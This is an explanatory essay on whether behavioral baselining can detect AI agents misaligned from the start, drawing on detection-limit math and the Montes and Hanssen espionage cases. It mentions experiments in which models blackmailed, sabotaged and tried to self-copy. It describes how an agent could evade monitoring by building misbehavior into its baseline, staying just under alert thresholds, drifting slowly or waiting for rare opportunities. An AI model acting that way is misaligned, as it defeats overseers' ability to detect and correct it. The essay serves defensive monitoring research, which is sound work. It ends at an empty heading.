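# Can behavioral baselining catch an AI agent that is misaligned from the start?

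## What behavioral baselining compares, and which agents it may miss

Behavioral baselining is a security monitoring method in which software builds a model of normal behavior from records of past activity and raises an alert when later activity departs from it. Companies use it mostly on employee accounts, where a sign-in at an odd hour can trigger an alert even if the password was correct. Security firms now also sell it for AI agents.

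Behavioral baselining detects differences between two sets of records. An agent that was already pursuing the wrong goal when recording began may never produce such a difference. Similarly, the spy Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency, so her records there included no earlier period of loyal work to compare against. How much baselining can still detect in such cases depends on which records it compares and on a mathematical limit that applies to every detector.

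### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands, querying a database or sending messages. It chooses each action based on earlier results and often acts with the permissions of the person who assigned the task.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, calls an AI model misaligned when its goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and adds that the definition also works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity."

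The Apollo memo starts from a US government definition under which insiders use authorized access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly." Since this does not require malice, it can cover AI models whether or not they have intentions. Models already have such access. Pistillo and colleagues list models on classified networks of the US Department of War and a military AI platform with more than 1.3 million users. Yet most government rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel," which may leave AI models outside the programs that monitor insider risk. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing, continuous monitoring, and further controls for models that get past both. Their evidence of harmful conduct (blackmail, sabotage, and attempts by models to copy themselves to other systems) comes mostly from experiments, and they concede that behavior in a contrived test need not recur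 in deployment, so the comparison with human insiders is better supported for access than for conduct.

The security firm Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers and found that 78% already include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). At 95% of the companies, an AI agent or other autonomous system had some link to an insider incident in the past year, though that figure includes both trivial and serious incidents.

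### From records to alerts

Take a company that runs a coding agent. Baselining it involves six steps.

1. The company records what the agent does: each file it opens, each command it runs, each message it sends, with the time and the account.
2. Engineers turn the records into features, which are measurable quantities such as commands per hour, the share of files the agent has never opened before, or the order in which it uses its tools.
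3. Software fits a model of normal behavior to the features. A simple model holds an average and a spread for each one; a more elaborate model estimates how probable a whole sequence of actions is.
4. Software gives each new observation an anomaly score, a number for how unusual it is. If the agent normally runs 40 commands an hour with a standard deviation of 5, an hour with 60 commands lies four standard deviations out and scores high.
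5. Engineers set a threshold. They might choose the score that only 1% of the baseline records exceed.
6. An analyst reads each alert and decides whether anything is wrong.

*The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, an article by Sharad from the security firm Splunk, describes much the same sequence and treats the choice of features as central. That choice determines what the later steps can find. An agent that plants a security hole in a program may open the same files and run the same commands as an agent that writes sound code, in which case features that only count actions can't distinguish the two.

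The recording of an agent's behavior can also fail. In *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), a software company's security chief describes AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may have the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

### Which records count as normal

An own-history baseline compares an agent with its own past behavior. If a coding agent has sent no email in three months, its first email gets a high anomaly score. A peer baseline compares the agent with others in the same role over the same period, so the email stands out if the company's forty other coding agents send none. Human peers are a fairly independent check, since forty accountants seldom share one secret motive. But forty agents that run on the same model are copies, so behavior driven by a goal they all acquired in training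 will look normal for the group.

An outside reference is a standard that comes neither from the monitored agent nor from its copies, such as a written rule that coding agents may not send email, or the behavior of a different model on the same tasks. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a system that can compare the behavior of different models. Its software summarizes the actions of several groups of agents and highlights those that one group takes disproportionately often. A person then judges whether the highlighted actions are suspicious.

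Baselines can also be rolling or frozen. Software recomputes a rolling baseline from recent data, for instance every night from the last thirty days. A frozen baseline stays fixed at an earlier period, such as the agent's first month in service. Both have drawbacks because legitimate work changes too. Martin and Mercer point out that vendors can alter parts of a proprietary AI system without the user's knowledge. A frozen baseline could then keep triggering alerts about a harmless update, while a thirty-day rolling baseline would incorporate the update within a month, along with any other changes.

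Security teams disagree about how well they baseline AI agents. In a survey by Abnormal AI, a firm in the same market, more than 81% of respondents said their organizations rely heavily on behavioral anomaly detection. Nearly half said their organizations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five said they were very or extremely effective. Pogorelec explains that the task is difficult partly because an agent can choose steps nobody specified, so an analyst may need to know the agent's assignment to make sense of an action.

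### The limit on every detector

The detection rate is the share of bad cases that raise an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. A lower threshold generally raises both. AUC measures performance across all thresholds: it is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random harmless one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfection. (What share of the alerts point to bad cases depends also on how rare bad cases are.)

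How good these numbers can get depends on the total variation distance between normal and bad behavior. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Write P for normal behavior and Q for bad behavior, both as the monitoring system records them. For a finite list of possible actions the distance is

D = ½ × the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all actions x.

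A detector, at bottom, is a choice of which observations raise an alert. Call that set A. The detection rate is Q(A), the false alarm rate is P(A), and their difference cannot exceed the largest difference that any event allows. So

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ D.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses this inequality to study software meant to tell AI text from human writing, but the inequality holds for any two distributions.

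Suppose 70% of a harmless coding agent's actions are reading files, 20% are editing them and 10% are running commands, while a misaligned agent's shares are 68%, 21% and 11%. The differences are 2, 1 and 1 percentage points, and half their sum is 2 points, so D is 0.02. The best possible detector raises an alert at every edit and every command, which flags 32% of the misaligned agent's actions and 30% of the harmless agent's. Alerting only on commands would do worse, flagging 11% and 10%. No way of scoring single actions can make the gap larger than two percentage points, because the record contains only each action's type.

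Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a ceiling for AUC, which is ½ + D − D²/2. The two formulas together give these upper limits:

| Distance D | Highest possible AUC | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 3% |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Longer records help because the limit applies to whatever unit the software scores, and a day of actions can differ from normal more clearly than a single action. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) cites a result that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/D² independent observations, or about 2,500 in the coding example. With that many actions, the best test's detection rate would exceed its false alarm rate by roughly 74 points. But that test uses both distributions, and a baseline describes only normal behavior, so nobody knows in advance to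 look for one extra point of edits and one of commands. An agent's actions within a task also depend on one another, so 2,500 of them provide less information than 2,500 independent ones. If D is exactly zero, collecting more records doesn't help.

Variety among harmless agents makes detection harder. Garland shows that if one detector must keep false alarms below a set rate for every individual, its detection rate cannot exceed that limit plus the distance from the bad behavior to the *nearest* harmless individual. Suppose a company has one harmless agent whose job is to probe the network for weaknesses, and its records lie within 0.05 of a misaligned agent's. If the company allows each agent at most 1% false alarms, it can detect at most 6% of the bad cases. One of Garland's remedies for universities is a profile of each student's earlier writing. This is an own-history baseline, and it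 helps only if the student really wrote the earlier essays.

### Three agents that keep the distance small

Baselining works best on a hijacked agent, whose behavior changes as soon as it reads instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise* (Willbanks, 2026), an article from the security firm Exabeam, gives an example in which an assistant that used to summarize source code begins to open new repositories, call new programming interfaces and send messages outside. If such actions never occurred in the baseline and now make up 30% of the total, D is at least 0.3. Ten independent actions would then have a 97% chance of including at least one of them, and there would be few false alarms.

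An agent misaligned from the start can put its misbehavior into the baseline. If it has been writing weakened code since its first day, its later records follow the same distribution as its earlier ones. When the baseline is the agent's own history, D is therefore zero, and the detection rate equals the false alarm rate. A threshold that 1% of the baseline records exceed will flag about 1% of the later records, and the flagged records will be no worse than the others.

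Such an agent might instead behave well until a rare opportunity comes. Its baseline would then contain no harmful acts, so the first one may look very unusual, but there is little to detect before it happens. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that if two models differ only on a small fraction of inputs, the distance between their outputs on a random query is no larger than that fraction. If the opportunity arises in one task in a thousand, D is at most 0.001 per task, and a thousand independent tasks have only a 63% chance of including the opportunity. Even when the record contains the harmful act, the alert may come after the damage.

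A rolling baseline misses slow drift because each step is small. Suppose the coding agent's share of commands rises from 10% to 70% over thirty weeks, two points a week, while its share of reading falls to match. D is 0.02 each week when measured against the week before, but reaches 0.60 when measured against a baseline frozen at the start. The frozen baseline can catch this drift, but it also raises alerts about every legitimate change in the agent's work over the same thirty weeks. Drift can also happen without the agent planning it. Martin and Mercer mention "prompt-rot," in which well-meaning developers gradually modify an AI system's instructions until it behaves differently.

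An agent that learns the baseline can keep its behavior within it. If alerts begin at 50 commands an hour, it can run 45. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be better than people at learning to avoid detection, because they can take in more information and find more patterns in it. This is a forecast with little direct evidence behind it. In related work on text, Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, produced output closer to human writing.

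Staying close to the baseline restricts what an agent can do. If a harmful action never occurs in normal work and the records distinguish it from harmless actions, an agent that stays within a distance of 0.02 from the baseline can devote at most 2% of its actions to it. This limit disappears when harmful and harmless actions leave the same record.

### The case for baselining, and the doubts

Proponents of behavioral baselining point to gaps in other controls. An identity check establishes who acted, and an authorization check establishes whether the rules allowed it, but Sharad observes that neither establishes whether the action was expected. Willbanks adds that risk often builds up over a sequence of permitted steps, which a rule written for single events will miss. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI, reports that one expert called anomaly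 detection the best available approach to threats that nobody has described yet. The same expert warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal behavior. Other interviews for the study suggested that in cybersecurity, handwritten signatures of known attacks have historically worked better than automated anomaly flags.

Sharad and Willbanks write for firms that sell this monitoring, and neither article gives a detection rate. Their examples are mostly of agents that change. Sharad also lists agents with a faulty configuration or too many permissions as risks, but these faults can exist on the first day. If they do, a baseline built from the agent's own history will include their effects. Both writers also look beyond an agent's own history. Sharad would check whether the agent has drifted from its role or its peers, and Willbanks would check for violations of defined guardrails.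 The guardrails look more useful than the baseline against an agent misaligned from the start, provided someone has written the relevant one.

Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute discuss insiders in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025). They write that most known human insiders turned harmful after joining their organizations, and that fewer had hostile intentions from the outset. The known cases favor a method that detects change, but they leave out infiltrators who never gave themselves away. Martin and Mercer warn that the most capable insiders may never be found. An organization could likewise unknowingly deploy an AI system that already has a harmful propensity.

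Martin and Mercer report that practitioners still struggle to identify valid and reliable predictors of insider risk even in people, and it is harder still to know which early signs matter in AI. In their longer paper, they call the evidence on the origins of insider risk "flimsy" for both humans and AI. An anomaly score does not show which signs matter, since it measures only how unusual something is.

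Martin and Mercer include automated monitoring among the measures that carry over from people to AI, but they class it as an "in-trust" measure, used after an organization has granted access. "Pre-trust" measures come before that, and at this stage a model is easier to test than a job applicant because evaluators can run many tests on it quickly. Martin and Mercer also propose that, after deployment, models from different vendors check one another's outputs, much as colleagues might notice something wrong with a coworker. These checks would provide an outside reference for comparison, but they offer the proposal as an idea to explore and report no trial of it.

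## Ana Montes: a spy recruited before she joined the agency

Ana Montes spied for Cuba throughout her career as an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces military intelligence for the Pentagon. She started there in September 1985 and stayed until the FBI arrested her at work on September 21, 2001. According to current and former intelligence officials cited in a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes, she essentially compromised every method the United States used to watch the Castro government. Damage assessments cited in SpyTalk's *The Perfect Spy Was a Cuban Agent* found that she exposed at least four American agents in Cuba. She pleaded guilty in 2002 and received a 25-year prison sentence.

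The most detailed official account of the checks she passed is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). The office's staff went through more than 250,000 pages of documents and interviewed 78 current and former government employees, as well as Montes. Much of the public version is redacted, including most of the pages on how investigators found her.

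### Recruitment and hiring

Montes started at the US Department of Justice in December 1979 as a clerk typist. The FBI checked her background the following March and found nothing unfavorable, and she received a top secret clearance. While at the department, she took a graduate course at Johns Hopkins University, where she became angry about US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. A fellow student scouting for Cuban intelligence apparently knew her views. In the summer of 1984, the student asked whether she would translate news articles for friends. That December she had dinner in New York with a Cuban intelligence officer and agreed at once to help. In March 1985 she traveled secretly to Cuba by way of Madrid and Prague.

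Montes applied to the DIA three months later. During plea negotiations in 2002, her lawyer said the Cubans had steered her toward the agency and helped with the application. She always denied this. Either way, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General says she was fully recruited and trained when she started work on September 30, 1985.

### The checks she passed

Montes knew when she applied that the DIA, unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency, did not give applicants a polygraph (lie detector) test. The DIA interviewed her, raised no objection, and began a full background investigation two days after she started work. In February 1986, before investigators had finished, it used a waiver to give her access to its most restricted category of intelligence.

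The background investigation ended in June 1986 and found problems, including a falsification that cast doubt on Montes's trustworthiness. One official had also suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed US policy in Nicaragua. Montes told an investigator that she was loyal and had a citizen's right to disagree with her government. She was still on probation, so security staff asked whether the agency should dismiss her. Officials could not agree whether this was a security or personnel matter, and they took no formal action.

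Montes had her first periodic reinvestigation in 1991. Five coworkers and supervisors spoke well of her. Montes volunteered that she had lied about her past when she applied, and said the lie had bothered her ever since. The official who reviewed the file was still somewhat concerned about her honesty and noted a tendency to "twist the truth." But the lie was six years old by then, and the agency renewed her access.

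These reinvestigations had a limitation that also affects behavioral baselining. An initial background investigation went back ten to fifteen years, but a reinvestigation covered only the years since the previous investigation. The 1991 reinvestigation went back only to 1986, and the next only to 1991. Only the first investigation covered the months when Cuba recruited Montes, and it missed the recruitment.

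Meanwhile, the agency promoted her in 1986, 1987 and 1988 and gave her a civilian service award in 1990. She moved to Cuban affairs in February 1993. The journalist Jim Popkin (2013) counts ten special recognitions in all, including a certificate that George Tenet of the CIA gave her in 1997. He also reports that she passed a DIA polygraph in 1994. The Cubans had taught her a way to cheat, but nobody knows whether it helped her pass.

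### A coworker's warning

On February 24, 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group based in Florida. The next day Montes joined a crisis team at the Pentagon. A coworker later heard that she had taken a phone call there, become visibly agitated and left at 8 p.m., two hours early. Montes said she had been exhausted and had left sometime between eight and ten. CNN (2016) reports that she broke protocol by leaving before anyone had dismissed her.

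The coworker had other reasons for concern. Montes had criticized US policy toward Cuba. On February 23, the day before the attack, she had arranged for government employees to debrief representatives of a Washington think tank that had just taken retired American officers to Cuba. Within about two days, a representative of the think tank was telling reporters that the United States shared the blame for the attack. The coworker suspected that Cuban intelligence had staged this sequence of events with Montes's help to influence American opinion, and reported the suspicion to DIA security in April 1996. An FBI account quoted in WTOP's *City of Secrets* describes the coworker as "acting on a gut feeling."

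Scott Carmichael, a DIA special agent, interviewed Montes on November 13, seven months after the warning. At first she thought the interview was part of her regular reinvestigation. When she realized that it was about the planes, she relaxed and answered every question satisfactorily. Carmichael then spoke to other officials who knew about the February 23 meeting, and they confirmed her account. He could not substantiate the coworker's allegations, so he closed the case. He later told Popkin that he had thought she was lying and had been left with a "nagging doubt." He said this long after her arrest, so hindsight may have affected his memory.

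Her second reinvestigation was under way at the same time, from September 1996 to March 1997, and found nothing of concern. Stephen McCoy, in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant, and Search Warrants*, the FBI's sworn statement of its case, reports that she bought a laptop on October 5, 1996. In 2001 the FBI recovered a message on it from her Cuban handler, telling her to go to a Washington subway station on Saturday, November 23, ten days after the DIA had questioned her. In May 1997 the DIA admitted her to a top secret program that only one other person in her office knew about, and she wrote to the Cubans that this had happened "just today."

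### How she carried information out

Montes decided early on to memorize classified documents rather than take them out of the building, because guards at DIA facilities inspected bags at random and she wanted to leave no paper trail. According to Popkin, she memorized briefings page by page while eating lunch at her desk, then typed them up at home in the evening and saved them to floppy disks. Every two or three weeks, usually on a weekend, she met a Cuban handler in a Washington restaurant.

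She was just as careful with the agency's computers. She believed the DIA could trace what its employees looked up, so she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her job. She told the Cubans she would not seek information outside her area.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General concludes that the agency's warnings about computer monitoring may have deterred Montes from downloading files. Even if they did, Cuba lost little, because Cuba was her assigned subject from 1993. The agency's systems therefore recorded an analyst reading about her own subject.

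### How investigators identified her

The uncensored parts of the review give only an outline. By April 1998, officials from the FBI and other agencies were discussing an unidentified Cuban agent inside the US government. They knew this person had traveled to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay, and they treated the trip as a key lead. The early opinion was that the agent worked at the CIA. Investigators looked for military travel records, but the Air Force command that kept these records routinely destroyed them after six months.

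In written comments printed with the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's findings, the DIA adds that its agents picked out Montes on the same day they learned the basic facts of the FBI's search. They checked her travel vouchers. The FBI at first rejected her as a suspect, and DIA agents needed several contentious meetings to change its mind. According to the review, she was able to continue spying for "a number of years" because the agencies were reluctant to share information.

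Later accounts give more detail, based largely on the memories of the people involved. In Popkin's version, an intelligence officer told a DIA analyst in September 2000 that the FBI had spent two years looking for a Cuban spy. The FBI knew the spy had high-level access to intelligence on Cuba and had bought a Toshiba laptop. Carmichael and a colleague ran some of the clues through the DIA's employee databases and got more than a hundred matches. After about twenty names, Carmichael came to Montes, remembered the 1996 interview, and was sure she was the spy. CNN says he compared the date of the Guantanamo trip with a list of DIA employees. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Popkin's later book, *Code Name Blue Wren*, the first clues came from an investigation of a Cuban spy ring in Miami.

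These accounts agree that the search began with information from outside the DIA. The coworker's warning, which the agency had dismissed, also helped because it gave Carmichael a reason to single out one name among a hundred.

The FBI opened a full investigation and followed Montes for months. Agents might have watched her longer in the hope of finding her contacts, but after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the DIA was about to give her work on targets in Afghanistan, so its director insisted on an arrest.

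### What a baseline would have compared

No behavioral baselining system monitored Montes, so any account of what one would have found is a reconstruction. A baseline of her own history at the DIA would have started in the autumn of 1985, when she was already a Cuban agent. Her loyal years on record were at the Department of Justice, where she processed requests for documents. Comparing those years with her work at the DIA would have shown a large change, as it would for any paralegal who became an intelligence analyst.

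Her work at the DIA also changed, with her managers' approval. She moved from covering El Salvador to covering Nicaragua in 1990 and Cuba in 1993, and each move changed what she needed to read. Software might have raised an alert both times, but an analyst would then have looked up her new assignment and closed the alert.

The sharpest change in her behavior that Popkin describes came in 1998, after the FBI uncovered the Miami ring. Her handlers broke off contact for months, and she suffered panic attacks and insomnia. If a monitoring system had detected her distress, it would have raised the alert while she was out of contact with them.

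A simplified example shows what steady misbehavior does to the arithmetic. Suppose an employee opens 105 files every working day, and five of them are for a foreign government. She has done this since her first day. Her own average is 105, so her expected deviation from it is

105 − 105 = 0.

It stays at zero after ten years. If her count varies a little from day to day, a 1% threshold will still flag two or three days in a working year, but only by chance.

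A peer baseline does show a difference. Suppose her loyal colleagues average 100 files a day, and their personal averages have a standard deviation of 10. She then stands

(105 − 100) / 10 = 0.5

standard deviations above the group. If the averages follow a bell curve, about 31% of loyal colleagues open at least as many files as she does.

More days of data do not move her further out. To see why, suppose that everyone's count also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 20. Averaging over many days removes this daily variation, but the differences between people remain:

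| Days averaged | Standard deviation among loyal colleagues | Her expected distance from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 files | 0.22 |
| 30 | 10.6 files | 0.47 |
| 250 | 10.1 files | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 files | 0.50 |

After 250 days, an analyst can be almost certain that her true average is above 100 files. But that is a poor reason for an alert, because about 62% of loyal colleagues have true averages at least five files above or below 100.

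Now suppose that spying adds five files a day to what each spy would otherwise read. A threshold of about 123 files would flag 1% of loyal colleagues and only 3.4% of these spies. The total variation distance between the two groups is about 0.20, so no other threshold on this count would do much better.

Detection works much better for someone who starts spying partway through. Suppose an employee has 250 loyal days on record and then starts opening five extra files a day. Comparing the next 250 days with the first 250 would detect about 68% of such people at the same 1% false alarm rate, provided that the days are independent and nothing else about the work changes. Comparing people with their own history works well here because it cancels out the differences between them. Montes was recruited before she joined, so her baseline would have included the spying and the comparison would have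 canceled that out too.

### Peer comparison and records from outside work

A real system would use more than one measurement, and extra features can improve detection even when extra days of observation cannot. If sixteen independent features each put a spy half a standard deviation from her peers, and the direction of each difference is known, the combined distance is two standard deviations. The detection rate at 1% false alarms then rises from 3.4% with one feature to about 37%.

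Sixteen such features are hard to find in what is known about Montes. She did not download classified files, and her searches matched her job. She avoided office parties and seldom left her desk, and colleagues nicknamed her "la otra," the outsider. Many loyal people behave this way, and her managers rewarded her hard work.

Requests for access look more promising. According to Popkin, the coworker who reported her was troubled by how aggressively she sometimes tried to get sensitive information. A system could have compared how many requests she and other analysts made. But she was the agency's senior analyst on Cuba, so few people had a comparable job, and she had a good reason to ask.

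In March 1992 she also requested her own security file under a privacy law, then photographed the investigators' reports and gave them to the Cubans. Few of her colleagues may ever have made such a request, but her earlier job had been to handle requests like it, and the agency released the file without apparent suspicion. A peer baseline might have put her on a list of somewhat unusual people, but the public record gives little reason to think it would have put her near the top.

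The travel records that helped identify Montes were not anomalous, because a trip to Guantanamo is normal for an analyst who works on Cuba. Her trip became evidence only because investigators had learned from another source that the Cuban agent had made such a trip at a particular time. Even with that outside information, the database search returned more than a hundred employees.

Records from outside the workplace would have shown more. McCoy lists the laptop, a shortwave radio on which Montes could receive coded broadcasts from Cuba, and 160 floppy disks that she bought between May 1993 and November 1997. These were ordinary purchases in the 1990s, and the disks averaged about three a month. Her phone calls were stranger, because between May and September 2001 she repeatedly called the same pager number from pay phones, although she had owned a cell phone since 1996.

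Her phone habits might well have stood out if someone had compared them with those of other cell phone owners. But the FBI saw most of these calls because its agents were already following her, and it needed court orders to search her home and handbag. Popkin reports that the bureau assigned more than fifty people to the case. No agency could watch every employee that closely, so these records were more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one.

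Montes's position resembles that of an AI agent misaligned from the start, with two differences. Montes carried information out in her head, which left no trace on the agency's systems. An AI agent usually has to send information through a channel that its operators can log, which makes it easier to monitor. But the agent's peers may be copies of the same model and share its misalignment, whereas Montes's colleagues did not share her allegiance to Cuba.

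Her case also cannot show how many similar spies the agency missed. Investigators can study Montes only because somebody outside the DIA had information about her, and one Pentagon counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that "we got lucky." At least two other Cuban agents, State Department analyst Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, were active in Washington at the time. They became much more careful after Montes's arrest, according to RANE (2009). They told an undercover source that they had still met Cuban handlers in six countries between January 2002 and December 2005. The FBI did not arrest them until 2009.

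## Robert Hanssen: an insider who understood the monitoring

Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, with long breaks, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He worked mostly in counterintelligence, the part of the FBI that looks for foreign spies. Unlike Montes, he left very unusual computer records, including searches of the FBI's case files for his own name. But the FBI reviewed such records only if someone had made an allegation.

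The main public account is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). It summarizes, in 31 pages, a much longer classified report for which investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and questioned Hanssen at length.

### Three periods of spying

Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976 and moved to its New York office in 1978. While still assigned to criminal cases there, he spent hours in an unmonitored file room reading about Soviet espionage, and worked out who some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources were. He transferred to counterintelligence in March 1979. That November he offered his services to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He stopped spying in the spring of 1981, after his wife found him reading a GRU message in their basement.

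In October 1985 he volunteered again, this time to the KGB, which paid him at least $500,000 over the next six years. His information contributed to the execution of at least three people who were secretly helping the United States. He broke off contact in December 1991 and later said he stopped out of guilt. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General doubts this, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Hanssen knew that the FBI and CIA had begun a new search for a mole. Apart from one failed approach to a Russian officer in 1993, he stayed out of contact until 1999, then spied until the FBI arrested him on February 18, 2001. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence.

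### Warnings that never reached his file

For years, Hanssen's colleagues saw him mishandle secrets. In the late 1980s he revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was debriefing. A supervisor heard about it, and colleagues tried informally to limit his access, but nobody documented the breach. In August 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dismissed the concern, and no FBI procedure required him to pass it on.

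As a unit chief, Hanssen broke into his colleagues' computers and read Soviet counterintelligence documents. He grew nervous and reported the break-ins himself, saying he had been demonstrating a security flaw, and his managers believed him. Later, while he was the FBI's liaison at the State Department, FBI computer specialists found password-breaking software on his machine. He said he had needed it to connect a color printer. The specialists referred the incident to a security manager, but Hanssen faced no consequences and nothing about it went into his personnel or security file.

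*A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), the report of a commission led by former FBI director William Webster, also describes a warning from another spy. In 1997 Earl Pitts, a former agent who had admitted spying for Moscow, told the FBI he had heard about Hanssen breaking into a computer. The FBI did not follow up because it already knew about the break-in.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General says these breaches showed that Hanssen was unfit to handle secrets, though they did not prove that he was a spy. His security file recorded none of them, so software that scored employees on their security files would have missed them.

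### Searches for his own name

In October 1995 the FBI introduced the Automated Case Support system, a searchable database of its investigations. Hanssen had full access to it from his State Department office, where he had no real supervision and at most a few hours of work a day. He used it to collect secrets and to check whether the FBI suspected him.

In his sworn statement supporting Hanssen's arrest, FBI agent Stefan Pluta gives examples of these searches from 35 dates between July 1997 and January 2001. On six dates Hanssen searched for his own name, and on two others for the street where he lived. On 24 dates he searched for "dead drop," a hidden place where spies and their handlers leave packages for each other. He also searched for "Foxstone," the park where he and the Russians left signals.

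Hanssen did this with his ordinary password and permissions, and the system recorded it. But the FBI checked audit trails only when somebody had alleged wrongdoing. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs found that some FBI systems lacked the resources for required audits. Senser, the FBI's security chief, testified in *Enhancements to the FBI's Internal Security* (2002) that the case system had included audit tools from the beginning, but that few users knew about them or how to reach them.

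In the spring of 1999, Hanssen came across the FBI's investigation of a KGB mole. He was the mole, but the FBI suspected a CIA officer, whose name Hanssen learned within a day. He later noticed that no new documents were entering the file and that agents had removed surveillance devices from the officer's home. He concluded that the FBI had closed the case and might start looking elsewhere.

### The wrong suspect

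The officer was Brian Kelley, whom former CIA chief historian Benjamin Fischer describes as the agency's leading expert on Soviet agents living under false identities. The FBI had decided early on that the mole worked at the CIA. A long investigation of Kelley produced no conclusive evidence, yet the FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that called him a significant KGB mole. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, investigators were convinced partly by his "ambiguous and sometimes suspicious behavior" and partly by a belief that an objective process had led them to him. They never opened even a preliminary inquiry into an FBI employee. The FBI later exonerated Kelley. Anyone who investigates anomalies risks the same mistake, because an innocent person who is watched closely will probably do something that looks odd.

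The FBI identified Hanssen with evidence from Russia. Time's *The FBI Spy* reports that investigators approached disaffected veterans of Russian intelligence in the fall of 2000, and that one supplied a piece of a plastic garbage bag with two of Hanssen's fingerprints on it. The FBI also obtained a recording of a 1986 phone call between a KGB officer and the unnamed spy. Two analysts who had worked with Hanssen for years recognized his voice.

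### What each baseline would have compared

Hanssen served loyally for more than three years before he began spying, so a baseline of his own behavior could in principle have started with honest records. But those years would have been a poor guide to his later work, because he spent most of them on white-collar crime and accounting, and the case system didn't come online until sixteen years after he first contacted the GRU. He also began improperly reading Soviet files before he began spying. If the file room had kept records, a baseline from early 1979 would have counted that reading as normal.

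Most of his jobs after 1979 gave him broad access to secrets. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs found that he usually collected material during his normal work as an FBI manager. From 1985 onward, much of what he gave the KGB was information he had learned in his previous post, so his records from that post might have looked the same if he had never contacted the KGB.

His long pauses create a different problem. After a few quiet years, a rolling baseline would have contained only the quiet years. A restart could then have raised an alert, if it changed what he did on FBI systems, but continued spying would soon have become part of the baseline too. In 1999 even the restart might have been hard to see, because he had kept checking on himself during the pause. Pluta lists searches on nine dates in the twelve months before July 1999, when Hanssen contacted the Russians again,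 and on fifteen dates in the twelve months after. If his underlying rate had not changed at all, and the dates were independent, an increase at least this large would still occur about 15% of the time. (The list gives only examples, so the full log might show a clearer change.)

A baseline frozen during the case system's first year might have done better, since the earliest search on the list dates from July 1997. But it would also have raised alerts about anything else Hanssen began doing as he learned to use the system.

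Peer comparison looks more promising. Counterintelligence agents have good reasons to look up dead drops, so that search alone would not have set Hanssen apart. But few can also have searched for their own name, their home address and a park near their home. Nobody has published figures on how often other agents searched for themselves, so it is impossible to calculate a false alarm rate. Still, the difference between Hanssen and his peers was probably much larger than any that Montes left in her agency's computer records.

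### A rule that needs no baseline

The FBI could have caught these searches with a rule that raised an alert when an employee searched for their own name or home address. The software would need a staff directory and a list of alternative spellings. It would work without data on what Hanssen did in 1978 or what his colleagues did, and whether or not he was loyal when recording began. The rule would have raised an alert by July 25, 1997, two years before he resumed spying and three and a half years before his arrest.

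In 2003 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General recommended an audit program to detect employees checking whether they were under investigation. The FBI had already begun to act by then. Time reports that Senser installed safeguards to detect searches like Hanssen's, and that he called the combination of a person's own name and "dead drop" "kind of a clue."

The case system already used one fixed rule. For some types of restricted case, an unauthorized search produced a "silent hit," which notified the agent in charge without telling the searcher that the case existed. The rule protected only files that somebody had restricted correctly. The FBI later found that about 500 of the documents Hanssen opened should have had tighter restrictions.

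Some rules are much harder to write. Nextgov's *FBI reviewing IT security* (2001) describes automated "tripwires" that notify officials when somebody looks at information unrelated to their work. That rule requires a definition of each person's work, and Hanssen's work involved a wide range of information.

Even the rule about names would produce some false alarms, because an FBI agent might search for their own name to find an old report. An insider could also get around the rule by having others run the searches. After his failed approach to the Russian officer in 1993, Hanssen monitored the FBI's investigation of the incident and had other FBI employees run computer searches on the officer, which a rule applied only to his own account would have missed.

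A similar rule for an AI agent might raise an alert whenever the agent opens the settings or logs of the system that monitors it. Engineers would have to make exceptions for agents that maintain the monitoring software. But the rule would work from the first day, even if the agent was already misaligned.

### Missing signals and unread ones

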